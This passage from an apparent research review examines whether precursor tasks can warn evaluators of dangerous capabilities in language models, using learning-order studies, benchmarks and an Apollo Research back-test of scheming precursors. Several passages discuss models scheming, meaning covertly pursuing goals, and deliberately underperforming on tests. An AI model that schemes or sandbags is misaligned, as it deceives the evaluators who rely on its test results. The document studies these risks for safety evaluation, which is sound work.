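where $\theta$ is the ability, $s(x)$ the effect of the wording, $r(h)$ that of settings such as how much randomness the software allows in the answers, $g(c)$ that of the surrounding instructions, and $\epsilon$ the chance error. Asking more questions shrinks only the last term. Suppose that a model could answer 80% of a set of questions, but the layout of the prompt costs it 50 points. A hundred questions will give a score of about 30%, with a standard error of under 5 points, and the evaluator will have a precise measurement of the wrong thing.

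Jo and Wilson propose assuming that the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways to ask a question, and they note that benchmarks usually contain only one wording of each. Evaluators could estimate average ability much better by varying the wording. But a safety test shouldn't measure average ability, because a malicious user will look for the wording that works best. An evaluator who wants to conclude that a skill is absent has to look for that wording too.

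A learner can also have a skill that works only within a larger task. Many fast typists cannot say which letter is to the left of G, though they type that letter hundreds of times a day. Similarly, a language model may write long programs with correctly matched brackets and still miscount the brackets when asked how many there are. The network in Abbe and colleagues' experiment is a pure case, because it has learned $x_1$ and uses it but outputs only the sum of all the terms. A tester who asked it for $x_1$ would get the wrong answer. Abbe and colleagues could tell that it had learned $x_1$ by comparing its output with $x_1$ over many inputs. This problem especially affects precursor tasks, because evaluators make them by isolating part of a larger task.

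If a model has a skill that it doesn't show on request, fine-tuning it briefly on examples should bring the skill out. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work even against a model that underperforms on purpose, as long as people can supply the examples, as they can for known security flaws. They think it fails for abilities beyond any human's, since nobody has the examples. This limit matters less for precursor tasks, which are easier than the dangerous task and usually within human ability. A precursor test with fine-tuning is probably better evidence than the same test without it, and evaluators can run it now.

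### Whether the next model follows the same order

Pupils in different schools have similar brains and syllabuses, so an order found in one school has a fair chance of holding in another, but AI models have less in common. Liu and colleagues found that several families of openly published language models acquired simple skills in much the same order during pretraining, but only when they counted a skill as acquired once a model reached a fixed level of accuracy. The finding also covers only pretraining, under the methods those developers used.

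A developer can reverse the order in which a network learns by changing the training method and keeping the same data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) study Muon, a newer method that they report was used to train DeepSeek-V4. In linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns a component of strength $s$ in time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified form of Muon works on all the components at once and finishes each in time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the strong one in a quarter of the time the weak one takes, while simplified Muon takes twice as long on the strong one and so finishes the weak one first.

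The same group also trained a small network to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing one underlying rule. The training data covered 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with gradient descent learned the shared rule and also got the other 35 pairings right. The network trained with simplified Muon mastered the same 14 but did badly on the rest, because it had learned each pairing separately. This second network would be an exception to a claim that the shared rule is a prerequisite for the 14. These are toy problems and small networks, so they don't show that DeepSeek-V4 lacks general rules, but they do show that whether a network needs a skill can depend on the training method.

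Differences in training data can also change the order in which models gain capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people miss, and an order observed in models trained on ordinary text would not cover that ability. If a developer instead filters out texts about dangerous pathogens, the model may fail a factual quiz that all earlier models with comparable laboratory skill had passed. If it still reasons well about experiments, a user who pastes in the missing facts could get much of the help that the quiz result seemed to rule out.

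Targeted reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to disrupt any order observed in pretraining, because a developer can give the model a vast amount of practice at something rare in ordinary text. Even when only the finished result is rewarded, though, the model needs some grasp of the parts. In the 20-step task again, a model that gets each step right 20% of the time will finish about once in 100 trillion attempts, so there will be nothing to reward. At 80% per step, it will succeed about 1% of the time, which is enough to train on. The model does have to learn the steps first, but only moderately well. An evaluator who set the pass mark at 90% for each step would record the model as failing every precursor when its developer could already begin to train it on the whole task.

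## Tests of prerequisite order in language models

Some developers publish their models' checkpoints, so researchers can check whether a language model learned the parts of a task before the whole. Most groups that have studied these checkpoints looked for an order of learning that models share. Only one of the studies below built tasks with known parts and counted how often models learned the whole task before its parts.

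### Tasks built from known parts

Emmy Liu and colleagues wrote 91 small tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, capitalizing a letter, changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital city. The other 38 are composites that chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers know the parts of each composite because they designed it, but they caution that a model may not do the task by following the same steps.

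They gave the tasks to ten openly published models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart (a token is a word or a piece of one). They defined a task's emergence point as the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of answers right. Copying came early in every model. Changes of case, word forms and translation followed, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

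To compare two models, they ranked the tasks by emergence point in each and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 for Crystal and Amber, two models from the same project that were trained on very different mixtures of data. Crystal's mixture was heavy in computer code.

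The agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached half of its own best score on a task, the mean correlation fell to 0.53. One pair, Pythia-1.4B and the largest OLMo-2 model, fell from 0.72 at a fixed mark of 50% to 0.09. The researchers suspect the relative measure, since a weak model whose best score is 4% "acquires" the task at 2%. That is a fair complaint, but the fixed mark has a flaw of its own. Any task that a model never learns goes into a tie at the end of its ranking. Suppose that two models both fail to learn the same share $f$ of a long list of tasks, and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders. The rank correlation is then

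$$\rho=\frac{3f}{3f+(1-f)^2}.$$

With $f=0.3$ this gives 0.65, and with $f=0.5$ it gives 0.86. So two models can have a correlation in the range the study reports just because both fail the same tasks. The models probably share more order than that, since copying came early in all of them, but 0.81 overstates how closely their sequences match.

Evaluators use fixed pass marks, so the fixed measure is the relevant one for them. It supports a difficulty order, in which tasks that are hard for one small model are also hard for the others. The composites help with the separate question of whether a model needs the parts.

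### When the whole came before its parts

Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composite cases emerged no earlier than their parts, 19 emerged before one part and 3 before both. They don't explain what the 76 cases are. The number is twice that of the composites (38), which suggests that they counted pairs of a composite and one part. But a pair includes only one part, so it could not be counted as "before both", and some composites, such as "run" to "GNINNUR", have three parts. Counting every composite in every model would give 380 cases. However the cases were counted, 22 of the 76 (29%) break the predicted order.

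That figure flatters the hypothesis in at least three ways.

If a composite skill and its parts all pass the threshold between the same two consecutive checkpoints, the tie counts as fitting the prerequisite order, even though an evaluator who tested at those checkpoints would have had no warning of the composite skill.

Some composites could hardly have broken the prerequisite order, because the models never learned them. Twelve of the 38 require writing a word backwards, and the researchers dropped tasks of this kind from a later analysis because accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. If these twelve make up the same proportion of the 76 cases, they account for 24, which leaves 22 exceptions among 52 cases, or 42%. This rough estimate is probably closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

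The tests of the parts are also shorter. The test for capital letters has 26 questions, one for each letter, while the test for words like "RUNNING" has 178. At any one checkpoint, a model that can answer 70% of each kind of question has about a 16% chance of scoring above 80% by luck on the 26 questions, and well under a 1% chance on the 178. Over twenty checkpoints, luck will often make the part seem to be learned before the whole.

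However, some of the study's exceptions may come from poor tests of the parts. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involved naming a first letter. The example for that simple task is a six-word sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t". The composites apply the same skill to a single word. A model might well be able to find the first letter of a word but not of a sentence, just as a pupil who fails 403 − 168 can still do a long division that never borrows across a zero.

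Some composite tasks can also be solved in ways their designers did not intend. One asks the model to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result, so that "Afghanistan" becomes "n". A model can skip the reversal and simply name the last letter of the original word. The designers left this shortcut even though they knew every part of the task, and evaluators who derive precursors from a sabotage or cyberattack scenario know much less about the possible routes.

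### Predicting the whole from the parts

Another result from the same study bears on the warning gap. For each task, the researchers extracted a function vector, a list of numbers from inside the network that represents the task as the model carries it out. They then used the accuracy curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict how accuracy on a composite task would rise during training, without looking at the composite's own curve.

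With both simple tasks and the other composites available, the average error was between 0.07 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only simple tasks, it rose for every model, to between 0.19 and 0.32. The curves of other composites evidently contain information that the curves of simple tasks lack. Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck.

An evaluator watching for a dangerous capability normally has scores on simple precursors but none on comparable finished capabilities. An average error of 0.2 or more is large when a decision may depend on whether a model scores above or below a threshold. The method also needs a model that can already do the composite task, because the researchers computed each vector only from prompts that the model answered correctly. It can reconstruct a past training run, but in its current form it cannot forecast a capability that no model has shown.

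### School mathematics

School mathematics has a published order, which makes it useful for comparing models with pupils. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) took 44 of the American Common Core standards, from kindergarten to grade 8, and wrote a program that generates problems for each. GPT-4 turned the symbolic problems into words, then translated its own words back into symbols, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answer had changed. In a hand check of 215 of the remaining problems, 210 were faithful to the original. The researchers tested 23 models.

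| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 87 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 70 | 59 | 78 | 57 | 38 |

Developers have since replaced all the models tested, but the pattern in the scores is still informative. Accuracy broadly falls as the grade rises. The one clear exception is that every model in the paper's table of results scored higher on grade 6 than on grade 5. The grade 5 problems include adding fractions with different denominators, and the grade 6 problems include evaluating squares and cubes. A pupil could learn either skill without the other, so the exception is evidence against using school grade to judge which problems are hard for models, but it provides little evidence about any particular prerequisite.

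Mishra and colleagues gave every model one worked example and no tools. GPT-4o, the best model overall, ranked 22nd on the standard for solving pairs of linear equations, while Gemma 2B, a very small model that ranked 22nd overall, came 11th. The researchers report that GPT-4o tended to replace fractions with decimal approximations in these problems, which made its answers wrong. It got 90% right when asked only to add or subtract fractions. Its poor score on the equations therefore reflects the method it used, and better elicitation is meant to keep evaluators from mistaking such a score for a missing ability.

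The most useful finding for testing prerequisites is that the models' skills were uneven. One model beat the other on all the standards in only 23% of pairs, so the models differed in more than overall strength. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had nearly equal overall scores, 62% and 63%. On a grade 4 standard for adding and subtracting large whole numbers, Gemma scored 94% and phi-2 scored 22%. (The paper's discussion describes this standard as multiplication, but it is listed and worded as addition and subtraction.) On comparing two fractions, phi-2 scored 90% and Gemma 19%.

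Phi-2 also solved 57% of the problems on multiplying fractions, which require multiplying numbers of several digits. Written multiplication involves addition, because the pupil adds up the partial products. A model that can multiply such numbers but cannot add large ones would be an exception to a prerequisite that most teachers would consider indisputable. This result is only suggestive, because the numbers in the two sets of problems may have differed in size and one prompt is weak evidence that a skill is missing. Phi-2's success at multiplying fractions was also fragile, falling to 8% when follow-up questions asked it to multiply the result by a third fraction or otherwise extend the problem.

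Phi-2 tended to ignore the product it had already worked out and try to multiply all three numerators at once, which it could rarely do correctly. GPT-4o's success at adding fractions fell from 90% to 61% when it also had to answer the follow-up questions. Whether either model counts as having the skill therefore depends on which results the evaluator uses.

### The order in which models learn school mathematics

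Mishra and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B, one of the models in the study of composites. The model was weak at mathematics, and finished training with at least 30% accuracy on only seven of the 44 standards. After 28,000 training steps, it did best on a kindergarten standard, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it was also doing relatively well on two grade 1 standards involving simple word problems. About halfway through training, it began to do well on a grade 6 standard, evaluating expressions with exponents.

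The model did not follow the school order, although its successes look similar to it at first. The set contains at least eleven standards from kindergarten to grade 2. One of the model's seven successes was in grade 6, so at most six could have been in those early grades, and at least five early standards never reached 30%. The model learned squares and cubes before it could reliably do sums within 100, though it may well have seen "5² = 25" often enough to recall it.

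The 2025 revision of the paper focused on the learning order. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, describes the work. The group tested a series of Olmo checkpoints on its problems and found that skills tended to appear in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training text is in no particular order.

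The finding that Olmo's learning order correlates with the curriculum is plausible, and teaching order cannot explain it because Olmo's training followed no syllabus. But schools also teach easier and more common material first, so we would expect the same correlation if models simply learned easy and common things sooner. Olmo could also have learned many pairs of skills in the opposite order despite a correlation over 44 standards, which matters because an evaluator relies on the links between individual skills.

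### Children's order of learning grammar

In 2023, Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King compared language models more directly with children. They trained 48 small models of the GPT-2 design from scratch, tested their grammar throughout training, and compared the results with data on 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. In the children's speech, simple sentences appeared first, then questions with words such as "what" and "who", then relative clauses ("the girl who saw the dog"). The three skills appeared in the same order in 46 of the 48 models.

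Three skills can be learned in six orders, so if each model had learned them in a random order, about eight of the 48 would have matched. The result is therefore far from chance, although 48 networks of one design give much less independent evidence than 48 children would.

The second finding, which matters more for prerequisites, is that the models improved at all three skills in parallel. Even the skills they mastered last were improving in the first steps of training. Suppose that a model's accuracy on relative clauses is always ten points below its accuracy on questions, and both climb steadily. With a pass mark of 80%, questions will always "emerge" first, but this real order reflects the skills' difficulty, since the model was learning both throughout.

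If a harder skill starts to improve early, alongside the easier one, a sensitive test of the harder skill will show the improvement, and evaluators don't need to test a separate precursor skill. But tests of dangerous capabilities are often all-or-nothing, so a model that gets halfway through a task scores zero.

### Does teaching the lower skill first help?

All the studies discussed so far observe an order without changing it. White and Gagné described an experiment that would teach a lower skill to some learners and withhold it from others. In a closely related study, *Skill-it!*, Mayee Chen and her colleagues drew the links they found between skills as a graph and used it to choose a model's training data.

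One example is writing questions in Spanish. In a collection of instructions for language models, this makes up 0.2% of the data, while Spanish as a whole makes up 5% and question-writing in any language 4%. A model that trains on random samples will get few examples of the combination. It may need fewer of them if it learns Spanish and question-writing beforehand or at the same time.

Choosing training data with the skill graph in mind produced substantial gains on some tasks. On an invented puzzle in which each variable's value depends on the one before it, accuracy was more than 35 points higher than with random sampling. In fine-tuning on the instructions, error on the target skill was 13.6% lower than with training on examples of that skill alone. The second result is surprising because one might expect direct practice to work best.

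Both results concern positive transfer. The models trained on the target skill alone still improved at it, though less, so for those skills the lower ones helped but weren't necessary. No one tested whether the models that succeeded without training on the lower skill had learned it along the way. Researchers could easily check this by retesting saved models.

Ordering the text for the whole of pretraining has had less effect. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with ordering by the age at which people learn words, by how common the words are, and by how varied the verbs are, in small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. Ordered text made the error signals that guide training less noisy in the smaller models. But the paper concludes that ordering works by making training steadier within each phase of learning, without creating new phases. This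 resembles the results from scrambled lessons, in which a sensible order made learning somewhat smoother and a poor one seldom prevented it. It is also mildly reassuring for evaluators, because it suggests that rearranging the text alone will not overturn the order in which a model learns, at least for models of this size.

### Failures on easy questions

A precursor test relies on the assumption that a model that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined this assumption in *Nature* in 2024 by comparing successive models in three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM) on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions. They rated the difficulty of each question by how hard people expected it to be.

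The models made more errors on questions that people thought harder. But no model family was free of errors at any level of difficulty, even the easiest, and the larger models improved more on hard questions than on easy ones. Newer models also tended to give plausible wrong answers where older ones had declined to answer.

How much scattered errors on easy questions undermine a precursor test depends on the pass mark. A model that can do the dangerous task might get 95% of the easy precursor questions right. On a ten-question test, it would fail about 40% of the time if the evaluator required ten correct answers, but only about 1% of the time if eight were enough. Such errors are therefore a reason to set generous pass marks, and they don't show that models lack the easy skills.

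Systematic errors are worse, because a lenient pass mark doesn't allow for them. GPT-4o's errors with decimals are one example, and errors on follow-up questions are another. In 2025 Ai2 still reported that strong models could fail simple follow-ups. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, and neither study can show how often the current ones fail at easy tasks. The *Nature* study does show that greater general ability did not eliminate these failures in models up to 2024.

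### A back-test of precursor tasks

These studies all use harmless skills. In July 2025 Apollo Research, where Pistillo and Stix developed their zones leading to a red line, published a check on precursor tasks for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, which evaluators do worry about. Apollo had earlier built tests of simpler abilities that it expected to matter for scheming, and later built tests that gave models the chance to scheme. It compared the results of 22 models on both sets and found that the earlier tests had low to medium power to predict the later results.

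That result is disappointing, especially because differences in general ability would normally make even unrelated capability tests agree somewhat.

However, a weak correlation does not refute the necessity assumption. A test of scheming measures a mixture of capability and propensity, that is, whether the model can scheme and whether it is inclined to when it gets the chance. A model may have every ability that scheming requires and not do it. Here is an invented set of 22 models in which the precursor is strictly necessary:

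| | Schemes in the later test | Doesn't scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the precursor test | 4 | 8 |
| Fails the precursor test | 0 | 10 |

Eight models pass the precursor test but don't scheme, some because they lack another ability and others because they are not inclined to. The correlation between the two results (phi) is only 0.43, which most people would call medium, even though no model that fails the precursor test schemes. For a developer deciding whether a failed precursor test is safe to rely on, the relevant number is the zero in the lower left cell.

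Even that count of zero exceptions would be weak evidence, because it covers only the four models that scheme. If the tests were unrelated, the expected number of exceptions among those four would be 1.8, and the chance of seeing none would be 7%.

If an evaluator sets the precursor's pass mark so low that 21 of the 22 models pass, there will be almost no exceptions, but the test will rule out almost nothing. A high mark will rule out many models, some of them wrongly. A back-test lets the evaluator try the whole range of marks and find the highest one that no scheming model fell below. Because the evaluator chooses that mark after seeing the results, it may not hold for the next model.

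Propensity causes a further problem that does not arise in the studies of pupils, because a child who can divide will usually try when asked. Later training can change a model's inclination to scheme without changing its abilities, so a new version may scheme where the previous one did not, with no new capability for a precursor test to detect. To test cleanly whether the precursor is necessary for scheming, evaluators need a scheming test that instructs the model to pursue the goal covertly, so that it measures ability alone. They can then count the models that pass this test but fail the precursor test.

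### Exception rates in models and pupils

The rates at which learners broke a predicted order look rather similar in the two literatures, but the studies counted different things.

| Study | What counted as breaking the order | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and Nathan, algebra students | Solves the story problem, fails the matching equation | At least 35% | Students who solve the story |
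| Murray, freight-car problem | Has the final skill, lacks a skill that stayed in the hierarchy | More than 25%, after allowing for guesses | Pupils who have the final skill |
| Liu and colleagues, composites | Reaches 80% on the whole before a part | 29%, perhaps 42% | Composite cases |
| Evanson and her co-workers, grammar | Learns three skills in a different order from children | 4% | Trained models |

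An evaluator needs to know what share of learners with the higher skill fail the test of the lower one, and only the first two rows estimate this. The grammar study has the lowest rate and is the least relevant, because its three skills were not constructed from one another and its rate describes whole sequences.

The rate for composites is harder to interpret. Koedinger and Nathan's students took their tests once, and an exception among them may have lasted for years. In a language model, a composite may have emerged only one checkpoint, or 20 billion tokens, before its part. A test during that interval would find an exception, but a test of the finished model would not. The model may also never have learned the part. The count of 22 does not distinguish these cases, though they are very different for a developer who tests during training.

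The tasks differ too. Murray's hierarchy was one analyst's theory about what momentum problems require, so an exception could mean that the theory was wrong. Composites such as "RUNNING" contain their parts by construction, so one would expect fewer exceptions there than among pupils. The rate is about as high, which is mildly surprising and suggests either that the models found other ways to produce the composites or that the tests of the parts were poor. I suspect the tests first, given the sentence used for first letters.

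Liu and colleagues have published their data and code, so it should be possible to calculate a comparable figure by counting how often a model fails one of the parts at checkpoints where it passes the composite. Splitting these exceptions by how long they lasted would also show how often a model gained a composite without warning.
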